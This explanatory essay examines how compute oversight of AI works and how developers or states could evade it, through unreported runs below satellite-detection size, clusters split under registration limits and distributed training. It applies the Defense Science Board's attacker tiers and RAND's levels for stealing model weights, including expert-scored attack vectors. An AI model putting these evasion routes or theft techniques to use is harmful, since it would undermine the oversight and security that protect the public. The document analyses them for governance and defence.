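# Applying cyber attacker levels to the evasion of AI compute oversight

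## How computing power is overseen, and why attackers are sorted into levels

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Compute oversight is the set of rules that track AI through that processing power. They include laws that require developers to report large training runs, registers of large computer clusters, export controls on chips, and treaties with inspectors, which so far have only been proposed. Those with a reason to evade these rules range from a company that would rather not file a report to a government with its own intelligence service.

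Computer security specialists have long sorted attackers into levels by their capabilities. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, published six tiers of cyber attacker in 2013, and the research institute RAND published five levels in 2024 for operations to steal the trained parameters of AI models. Applying such levels to people who evade compute oversight is a newer idea. Whether it works depends on what the rules count and how someone could evade the count.

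### Why regulators watch compute

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a vast set of numbers, using large amounts of data until its output improves. Developers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. General-purpose models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more FLOP to train them, so the total gives a rough early guide to what a model will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to set limits by a model's abilities but use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

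The fullest case for overseeing compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared compute with the other inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and compute scored highest on every property they considered. Large training runs are detectable because they need a building and a great deal of electricity; 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type for AI work, draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are countable, since each type has a known speed. (The H100 performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second, and analysts use it as a unit, the H100-equivalent.) Very few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on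 lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Algorithms lack these properties. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Detectability matters most for evasion, and smaller sites are harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellite images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or hotel. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well see smaller sites. Paper records can reveal more than satellite images. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million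 frontier AI chips to an owning company, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Even when a building has been found, an outside observer cannot tell which model, if any, the machines inside are training.

### The thresholds in late 2026

A compute threshold is a total number of FLOP, or a cluster size, above which a legal duty begins. The table lists the main thresholds. Its last column gives the number of H100s that would reach each one in 100 days, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

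| Rule | Line | What begins above it | Status, October 2026 | H100s to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | In force | about 1,200 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety disclosures, incident reports | In force | about 12,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | about 12,000 |
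| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Outright ban | Proposal only | about 120 |

European rules presume that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) objects that this threshold is fixed while the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, already uses the higher threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

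The 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP before California did, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre recounts in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It also required owners to report the location of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and met a minimum network speed. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still considers it a useful precedent because it showed that a government can administer such reporting, although nobody learned how accurate a company's reports would be if the company wanted to mislead.

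The draft treaty is far stricter than any of these. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times that much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility, and states would list it on a register updated every 90 days. Sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner who stays just under the cluster limit can run small jobs freely but cannot practically run a forbidden one.

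Other treaty advocates would set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only four gave numbers, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Ansari points out that the rules governments have adopted rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and that no authority has built an independent technical means of checking them. A run that just crosses the European threshold needs about 1,200 H100s for 100 days (see the last column of the table), which is roughly an eighth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If the developer did not report the run, there is no strong reason to expect an outsider to notice the building.

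### What evasion means

Evasion means getting or using compute in a way that keeps an applicable oversight rule from taking effect. A developer in Europe who stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not evading the threshold, and a laboratory is not evading a treaty that its country never joined. What counts as evasion therefore depends on how the rule is drafted. Article V of the draft treaty forbids states to break up or hide a cluster so that the pieces fall below the 16-chip limit, which makes the splitting itself a violation even if nobody trains anything on the pieces.

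Actors can evade oversight of computing power in five broad ways. They can buy chips outside the channels that suppliers and governments track. They can rent capacity from providers in a jurisdiction with looser rules, or from several providers that do not share information. They can spread hardware over many sites, each too small to trigger a duty or draw attention. A state can run or shelter a covert project and use state secrecy to hide it from inspectors. An intruder can steal computing time on other people's machines, though Sastry and colleagues think that owners can easily expel a hacker once they notice the intrusion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad among the weak points of any scheme that relies on tracing hardware.

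Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector who wants to rule out undeclared work has to account for the use of every known data centre and establish that nobody holds a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips. They ask for methods that would hold up even against a state determined to conceal a violation. The methods closest to ready are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. How well these would perform is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are. Needing more people therefore makes a project easier to detect, as does using more electricity.

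Spreading hardware over sites has become a more serious option because of distributed training, in which one model is trained on hardware at several distant sites connected by ordinary networks. In a conventional run, the chips share results after every step, which requires very fast connections and so, in practice, a single building or campus. In the newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own portion of the data, sometimes for hundreds of steps, before the sites merge their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Much of the case for compute oversight assumed that a large run needs one large, visible site. With distributed training, the same FLOP can come from many modest sites, and a cloud provider that hosts one portion may have no way of knowing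 that it belongs to a larger run.

The practical effect so far is smaller than this suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, but these are large companies, and Kryś and colleagues attribute the trend to the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place. Training over the public internet is harder to regulate, but it remains small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest such runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what leading models used at the time. Splitting training across eight sites instead of one also reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third.

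These internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up with the leading developers this decade. Fixed thresholds are easier to reach than the frontier, which keeps moving, and the runs already fall inside the band where the draft treaty requires approval. A volunteer network with the peak capacity of Folding@home, which pooled home computers for protein research, could in theory deliver 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold.

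### What attacker levels are for

No defender can stop every attacker. Keeping an amateur out of a computer network is cheap, while keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more and may still fail. An attacker scale helps people debate and decide which attackers to defend against. It ranks attackers by capability, usually some mix of skill, money, people and time, and describes each rank concretely enough for an engineer to identify the measures that would defeat it. The defender picks the highest rank worth stopping, pays for that much protection, and knowingly accepts the risk from the ranks above. A scale also makes security claims more precise, since calling a system "secure" means little without specifying which attackers it can stop.

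Researchers working on compute oversight already reason this way. Scher and colleagues estimate how soon chips could carry built-in monitoring. They base their estimate on figures from Aarne, Fist and Withers, which vary with the adversary. If competent states might try to break the mechanism but would face serious consequences if caught, an ideal solution would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions that might still be workable could be ready within months. Ansari distinguishes between commercial firms, non-state groups and states for similar reasons.

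Setting a threshold also involves choosing which adversaries to guard against, even when nobody says so. Scher and colleagues wanted a cluster limit high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident, but low enough that training across many small, unregistered sets of chips would be difficult. They chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller clusters would be too hard to find. They point to the same compromise in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because the parties could not reliably detect them.

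The suitable level of protection may change from one year to the next. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that pace, a model that takes 12,000 H100s to train in 100 days today would take about 150 H100s to train in the same time four years later. The cluster would shrink from one that satellites can find to one that fits in an ordinary building, and more people would be able to attempt the run.

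Borrowing a ready-made scale from cyber defence is attractive. But cyber scales rank people by what they can do to a system that someone else is defending, and a person who evades compute oversight may never break into anything. Evaders need chips, electricity, money and the silence of everyone involved, and a government could arrange all of that without a skilled hacker. Can a scale built for intruders still rank evaders correctly, and if so, what should it measure instead of skill at breaking in?

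## The Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers

The older of the two scales comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study of whether American weapons and command systems would keep working under cyber attack. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, commissioned it in May 2011. James Gosler and Lewis Von Thaer chaired the 24-person task force, which worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings from officials, intelligence staff, companies and national laboratories. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work if an opponent combined cyber attacks with the rest of its military and intelligence capabilities.

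### Why the task force wanted a ranking

Lynn had asked for ways to make military systems more resilient, meaning able to keep operating despite disruption, and for measures of whether resilience was improving. The task force looked for such measures in companies, universities and government and found none that could predict how secure a given system was. Tests can expose weaknesses but can't prove that a system has none. The size of a software change also doesn't predict its effect, since a few altered bits can disable a weapon's fire control, while millions of altered bits in less critical software may do little.

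A ranking of attackers gives planners a common language for discussing threats and responses, though it does not measure security. The Pentagon's own exercises showed the need for one. Red teams, testers who play the attacker, almost always broke into military networks using tools that anyone can download. They often caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The task force reasoned that if a few clever people could do that in a few days, an adversary with plenty of people, time and money could do far worse.

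### Use, find, create

The hierarchy ranks attackers by how they obtain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder into a system. Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already publicly known. Those in Tiers III and IV find flaws that nobody has reported. Those in Tiers V and VI create flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before it reaches the victim.

| Tier | Who the attacker is | Example |
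|---|---|---|
| I | Someone who runs malicious code written by others | Phishing email from an unknown sender |
| II | Someone more experienced, who builds tools for publicly known flaws | Spear-phishing email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | A skilled intruder who works with undiscovered methods and goes after executives | Theft of company data for sale to other criminals |
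| IV | A well-funded criminal or state team that discovers new flaws | Flame, a highly complex virus disclosed in 2012 |
| V | A state that alters products during design, manufacture or delivery | A hidden "time bomb" in hardware or software |
| VI | A state that combines cyber operations with all its military and intelligence means, at scale | The Soviet typewriter operation, described below |

Tier I attackers can start cheaply, using attack kits that the task force says sell for between $40 and $4,000. It describes the typical user as someone who wants to brag as much as to do damage. Tier II attackers tend to have a definite aim, such as stealing financial data. Tiers III and IV differ mainly in scale, as do Tiers V and VI. Tier IV attackers resemble Tier III attackers but work in larger, better organised teams. A Tier VI state could penetrate almost any target given enough time, and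 it has the money, people and equipment to run many such operations at once.

The table makes the line between Tiers II and III look clearer than it is. The task force's executive summary separates the lower pair of tiers from the middle pair by whether attackers use known flaws or discover new ones. Its chapter on the threat opens with a different division, in which the lowest class relies on code written by others and the middle class writes its own. A Tier II attacker writes tools for known flaws, and so falls in the lower group under the first division and the middle group under the second.

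The typewriter operation, which American investigators named GUNMAN, is the clearest example of what creating a flaw involves. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged IBM Selectric typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. Soviet technicians, who had access to the machines at customs checkpoints, had replaced a metal bar in each one with a look-alike that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. American security staff were expecting hidden microphones and missed the devices until an allied intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack warned them. Even then, about 25 National Security Agency engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification, and they disagreed at first about whether the component was a Soviet addition or one of IBM's own circuits. The task force thought a modern version, with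 a doctored chip inside a normal-looking package, was very feasible.

### Skill and resources on one ladder

The task force says that it ordered attackers by "level of skills and breadth of available resources". A single ranking can reflect both only if they rise together, and the taxonomy figure is built on that assumption. It is a pyramid that narrows as the number of capable attackers falls, and each tier shows how many dollars an attacker must invest to operate there. The written definitions give an amount only for the top two tiers, whose attackers can spend billions of dollars and years creating vulnerabilities.

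The assumption is reasonable for intruders, since discovering new flaws takes trained specialists, who cost money, and corrupting a supply chain takes an organisation with staff in many places. But the task force's material contains exceptions. Low-tier attackers can pick up very sophisticated tools once someone else has built and exposed them. States sometimes hire criminal or private groups as proxies, which gives a middle-tier organisation access to top-tier methods. Criminals with nothing like a great power's resources also routinely fit altered card readers to cash machines, a small-scale form of the hardware tampering that defines Tier V.

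These cases all involve attackers who get more capability than their budget suggests. The tiers give even less guidance on the reverse case, an organisation with billions of dollars and no hacking skill, which could still be a serious evader of compute oversight.

### The risk formula and the three policies

The tiers feed into a formula in which risk depends on three terms:

Risk = f(threat, vulnerability, consequence)

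Threat covers the adversary's intent and capabilities. Vulnerabilities may be inherent, like the accidental flaws in any complex software, or operationally introduced, meaning someone put them there on purpose. The consequences of losing a system may be fixable or fatal. The formula is more useful as a list of places to act than as a calculation, since the task force had found no way to measure how secure a system was. It also found no credible way to reduce any of the three terms to zero, so it argued for working on all of them together. At the time, the Pentagon was spending much of its money and effort on inherent flaws alone.

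The tiers rank attackers by capability, which together with intent makes up the threat term in a risk estimate. The task force names the United States among the countries at the top of the scale, although American cyber units are no threat to the Pentagon. Some definitions mention motives, such as the Tier III attacker's wish to sell stolen data, but motive does not set the rank. Turning a tier into a risk estimate therefore requires separate information about intent, vulnerability and consequence.

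Each pair of tiers calls for a different policy, and each policy works mainly on a different term of the formula.

Well-run defences can stop Tier I and II attackers by reducing vulnerability. The task force recommended automatic software updates, regular audits, constant monitoring and real penalties for careless users. It cited the State Department, which had begun scanning a network of 100,000 desktop computers every 36 to 72 hours and publishing the results so managers could see how they compared. Stopping crude attacks also reduces noise, giving staff time to hunt for more skilled intruders.

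**Tiers III and IV** call for defence plus consequence management. Updates cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported, so some of these attacks will succeed and the defender has to limit the damage. The task force's proposals include cutting off an infected part of the network, keeping a separate channel for urgent commands, and restoring systems from a trusted copy. The task force acknowledges that a patient attacker's hidden code can survive successive updates until it becomes part of the trusted copy, in which case restoring the system reinstalls it.

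The task force judged that nobody could fully defend against Tier V and VI attackers, and that protecting every military system from them was neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed deterring them instead, by threatening a response that would do them more harm than an attack could bring them gain. The threat is believable only if the forces behind it would survive the cyber attack, so the task force wanted to protect the nuclear arsenal and a small set of conventional forces kept apart from the rest, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. It estimated that this would cost more than $500 million a year for three to five years. Improving defences against the lower four tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months.

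Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. The task force concedes that tracing an isolated attack can be slow and difficult, but argues that an attack large enough to harm the whole country would need so much planning, over so many routes, that it would leave clues. This argument is much weaker for quiet operations than for attacks that do obvious damage. GUNMAN ran for years before anyone in the American government knew about it, and the task force writes that adversaries who infiltrated US systems were "almost never deterred". The task force relies on intelligence work to detect such operations, because testing and inspection rarely expose a well-made subversion. An unreported training run resembles the bugged typewriters more than an attack on a power grid, so the policy for the top tiers cannot carry over unchanged to compute oversight.

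### Cheap methods first, and few attackers at the top

The task force warns that a simple attack may come from a high-tier attacker. Strong attackers use the simplest method that will do the job, partly to save effort and partly to hide among the many weaker attackers who use the same method. They hold back their advanced techniques because a technique becomes much less useful once a defender has seen it. The 2008 breach of classified US military networks fits this pattern, since the task force rates the software involved as Tier IV, yet it got in on an infected flash drive.

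A crude attack is weak evidence of who is behind it, because the method sets a minimum for the attacker's tier but no maximum. Likewise, a small, clumsy scheme for acquiring chips would not show that the buyer is small or clumsy. Good basic defences that block cheap methods will not keep out a Tier VI state, but they force it to spend more and to risk exposing methods it would rather keep secret.

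The task force also claims that only a few countries reach Tiers V and VI, and names the United States, China and Russia. The published support is thin. For China it cites a 2011 counterintelligence report and a general's testimony to the Senate. For Russia it cites the history of GUNMAN, a Soviet operation that had ended almost thirty years earlier. The task force prepared classified versions of the study, so it may have had better evidence than it could publish.

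The claim matters because the task force expects deterrence to last only while the top attackers are a handful of states with a great deal to lose and the United States can identify the source of a major attack. It does not expect to deter terrorist groups or lone attackers, and relies on ordinary defence against them, assuming they stay in the lower tiers. If a group with little to lose acquired top-tier methods, perhaps as a state's proxy, neither deterrence nor ordinary defence would be a suitable response.

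### Use and criticism since 2013

Published commentary has focused more on the task force's alarming conclusions than on its ranking. *Defense Science Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats* (Rosenzweig, 2013), written for the legal site Lawfare by a former Homeland Security official, is an exception. Rosenzweig complained that much analysis of cyber threats was anecdotal, and he picked out the new tiers, along with the idea of running a risk analysis against them, as one of the study's contributions of longer-term interest. He did not test whether the tiers sort real attackers correctly.

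The Defense Science Board returned to its policy for the top tiers in 2017, when its *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* reported after two years of work. Gosler was again a co-chair, this time with James Miller. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Advisory Panel Outlines Initiatives For Cyber Deterrence*, the new panel again called for a core of strike systems that could survive a cyber attack and then respond. Progress had been slow. Federal News Network reported the panel's view that other nations' offensive abilities would far exceed America's ability to defend its critical infrastructure for at least another five to ten years, and that the weapons meant to deter such attacks were themselves vulnerable.

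The 2013 task force named two rivals at the top of its scale, while the Director of National Intelligence identified the four most cyber-capable adversary states in 2016, according to a passage on the security site OODA Loop. The lists measure different things, since a state can be among the most capable adversaries without reaching Tier V. The passage's first example is Iran, which flooded Wall Street firms with internet traffic in 2012 and 2013 and cost them tens of millions of dollars. Flooding a website doesn't require discovering a new flaw, let alone creating one, so even a state's costly campaign can look like low-tier work.

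The main difficulty for defenders using the tiers today is that most of the definitions are qualitative. Two analysts could interpret "well funded" or "highly technical" differently and place the same group in different tiers. RAND's 2024 levels reduce this ambiguity by specifying a head count, a time limit and a budget for each level.

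## RAND's five operational capacity levels for theft of model weights

RAND designed its scale for the theft of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them gets the product of a large training run without having to carry one out. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is meant to give AI companies and governments a shared way to describe who might try to steal a model's weights and what would stop them. It ranks attacks by operational capacity (OC).

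### The five levels

| Level and title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
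| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
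| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

Each row describes a reference operation. An attack belongs to a level if it is roughly as capable as the reference or less so. This leaves room for judgement, since a team of four with $3 million might be comparable to the OC3 reference despite a different head count and budget.

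The budget grows unevenly between levels, by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 to OC3, 10 to OC4 and 100 to OC5. At OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 each, which would hardly cover specialists' salaries, let alone their tools, so the figure makes sense only for an organisation that already owns most of what it needs.

### Ranking operations on a single scale

The Defense Science Board ranked attackers and had to warn that strong attackers often use simple methods. Nevo and colleagues avoid that problem by ranking operations. A skilled criminal group that targets one company for months is running an OC3 operation, but if it attacks many companies at random, the operation is OC2. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company worried about a particular state therefore has to estimate how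 badly that state wants its model, because the state's overall strength does not determine the level of operation it will use.

The titles in the table are only intuitive examples, so the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. The levels mark points along a continuum, so there is not necessarily a sharp break in ability between OC3 and OC4 operations.

Each level includes the capacities of every level below it. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale simplifies the differences between attackers in funding, expertise, head count, infrastructure and existing access to the target. They accept the loss of detail because companies and policymakers need to match increasingly capable models to increasingly strict security, which an ordered list lets them do. Anyone who expects an unusual attacker can pick the closest level and adjust the defences where the attacker differs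 from its definition.

Under RAND's levels, only access to the target can outweigh the other factors. A senior researcher who decides to steal the weights may have no hacking skill and little money, but still ranks at OC3, alongside a ten-person crime group with $1 million. Like the Defense Science Board's tiers, RAND's levels give little guidance on where to place a rich organisation without hacking skill.

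### How experts scored 38 attack vectors

To find out what an operation at each level could do, Nevo and colleagues compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from tricking an employee into revealing a password to seizing a building by force. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several of them testified to uses that had never become public.

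The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies and six in government national security posts. Experts proposed scores from 1 to 5 for each vector at each level, reviewed drafts, and then discussed them at in-person workshops. The published scores are rough averages, and the researchers discarded any opinion that documented cases contradicted. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so some scores may rest on a few opinions.

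Each score gives a range for the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 percent. For techniques meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

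Under this definition, an attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if it does not reach them. A complete theft usually needs several such steps, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a model. A score of 1 does not guarantee safety either, since the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

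The scores reflect willingness as well as capability. Experts judged whether the weakness was likely to exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would do so given the costs and risks. The Defense Science Board kept intent separate from capability, so comparisons between the two scales need to account for this difference. Counting willingness may explain why an armed break-in scores only 1 at OC3, although that level includes well-resourced terrorist organisations.

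Nevo and colleagues also describe the attacker in two ways. They refer to an arbitrary actor at the given level in the note to their scores, but to the actor best able to carry out the attack in their longer explanation. The difference is small for OC1 but large for OC3, where the best-placed actor may be a hacker for one vector and a disgruntled employee for another.

### What separates the levels

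The table below gives the scores for nine of the vectors. Its last two rows count all 38 vectors. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet identified.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that the target has failed to patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
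| Holding a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking through the target's services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Vectors that score above 1* | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| *Vectors that score 5* | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

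Nevo and colleagues treat a vector as feasible when it scores above 1. They report that eight vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their scores put nine vectors in this group. Eight become feasible at OC4, and military takeover becomes feasible only at OC5. The study's summary gives the number as "about a dozen". These differences do not affect the main finding that some defences are necessary only for a company that expects a state to attack it.

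Four of the nine vectors are technical:

- planting a backdoor in an access-control product
- reconstructing a model from its answers
- reading secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions
- breaking tamper-resistant hardware

The other five, which need no hacking, are getting past physical access controls, breaking in with weapons, military takeover, placing an agent on the staff, and gaining leverage over an organisation through investments or grants that look innocent at first. In the experts' judgement, then, patience, cover and physical force often set a state apart from other attackers. That is encouraging for applying the scale to evaders of compute oversight, since a scale built on hacking skill alone would leave those evaders out.

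RAND's estimates suggest that criminal groups, and not only states, can carry out supply chain attacks. The Defense Science Board had reserved tampering with products during manufacture or delivery for Tiers V and VI, but RAND's experts gave OC3 operations a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting in through a target's services and equipment. RAND's category is broader, however, since it covers compromised service providers as well as altered hardware.

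The largest jump is between OC2 and OC3, where 14 more vectors become feasible. Part of the jump is due to the move from one person to a team of ten, and part is due to insiders, whose access makes bribery or physical entry much easier to arrange. The published scores do not separate the two effects. From OC4 to OC5, only one more vector becomes feasible, but the number with a better than 80 percent chance of success rises from nine to 20.

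### From scores to security levels

The scores determine much of what each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, requires. A system at a given security level can withstand the operational capacity with the same number. Nevo and colleagues find the lowest OC at which an attack scores above 1 and assign defenses against that attack to the matching security level.

Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so a programme to detect disloyal insiders first appears at SL3. Gaining leverage through investments scores above 1 only from OC4, and investor vetting first appears at SL4.

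| Level | What the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, logs of who has access |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
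| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The rule is only a starting point. Measures interact, and a determined attacker may defeat one unexpectedly, which is why the higher levels need independent layers. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a researcher keeps a poorly protected copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy no matter how well the company guards the original. Nevo and colleagues settled the final lists by repeatedly consulting experts, and they present them as rough benchmarks, not as a standard for companies to certify against.

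Nevo and colleagues define SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to thwart most of its attackers. They judge that nobody can currently reach SL5, and that no internet-connected system can withstand the most capable states. Developing the missing security measures might take around five years.

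In a later essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, members of the same team wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and protect them from a top-priority state operation. They proposed a national programme to make SL5 possible, including government-owned data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. They also used the levels to judge companies' public promises. By their reading, Google DeepMind's plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties only reached SL2, which would not stop a crime syndicate.

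### Where the scale is least certain

OC3 combines two kinds of attacker: a crime group that has tools, staff and money but starts outside the organisation, and an insider who starts inside with little else. Their abilities differ, but Nevo and colleagues put them together because defending against either requires a comparable investment. The measures needed against each only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

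The experts largely agreed on what operations up to OC3 could do, but their views varied much more for OC4 and OC5. They agreed on most digital attacks but differed over physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence, where states have the greatest advantage. They disagreed even more about defences. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

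Public evidence cannot settle these disputes because successful state operations tend to stay secret. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore understate what states can do, and Nevo and colleagues warn that their own scores may too.

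Budgets are also misleading because analysts often measure an attack by what it would cost from scratch, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through its Chrome browser. States build up tools, staff and access that they reuse across many operations, so the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower.

These earlier investments are large. Nevo and colleagues cite press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and note that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. North Korea, a much poorer country, allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year.

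The OC budgets cover only the specific operation, and the definitions list earlier spending as "infrastructure". Two attackers could each spend $10 million and have very different prospects, depending on what they already own. A hacking tool can serve several operations at once, as long as defenders don't discover it, but a chip in use for one training run cannot also work on another.

The scores for states also assume that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights without being noticed. Nevo and colleagues warn that a company would find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home. The scale has no level for a government that controls the territory where the target is. This omission matters little for most weight theft, but a government sheltering a forbidden AI project would control the territory that outside inspectors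 need to examine.

### RAND's own transfer to algorithmic insights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later applied the scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. This gives an early indication of how well the scale transfers to other uses. Because better techniques reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, stealing them can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

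The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use RAND's five operational capacity (OC) levels word for word. They also keep the nine categories of attack and the principle that each security level is meant to counter the OC level with the same number. The older security levels are renamed WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, to avoid confusion. A company first has to protect its models at a suitable WSL and then add the measures for insights. The two levels need not match, so a company might reasonably choose WSL4 for its models and ISL2 for its techniques.

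The account of what a thief wants and how the thief might get it had to change. The weights of a large model fill terabytes of storage, and a company can keep them on a few servers. An insight may exist in code, in documents and in several researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable ones could be explained in a phone call. A hidden microphone or a glimpse of a whiteboard is only a minor step towards stealing weights, but it can be enough to steal an insight.

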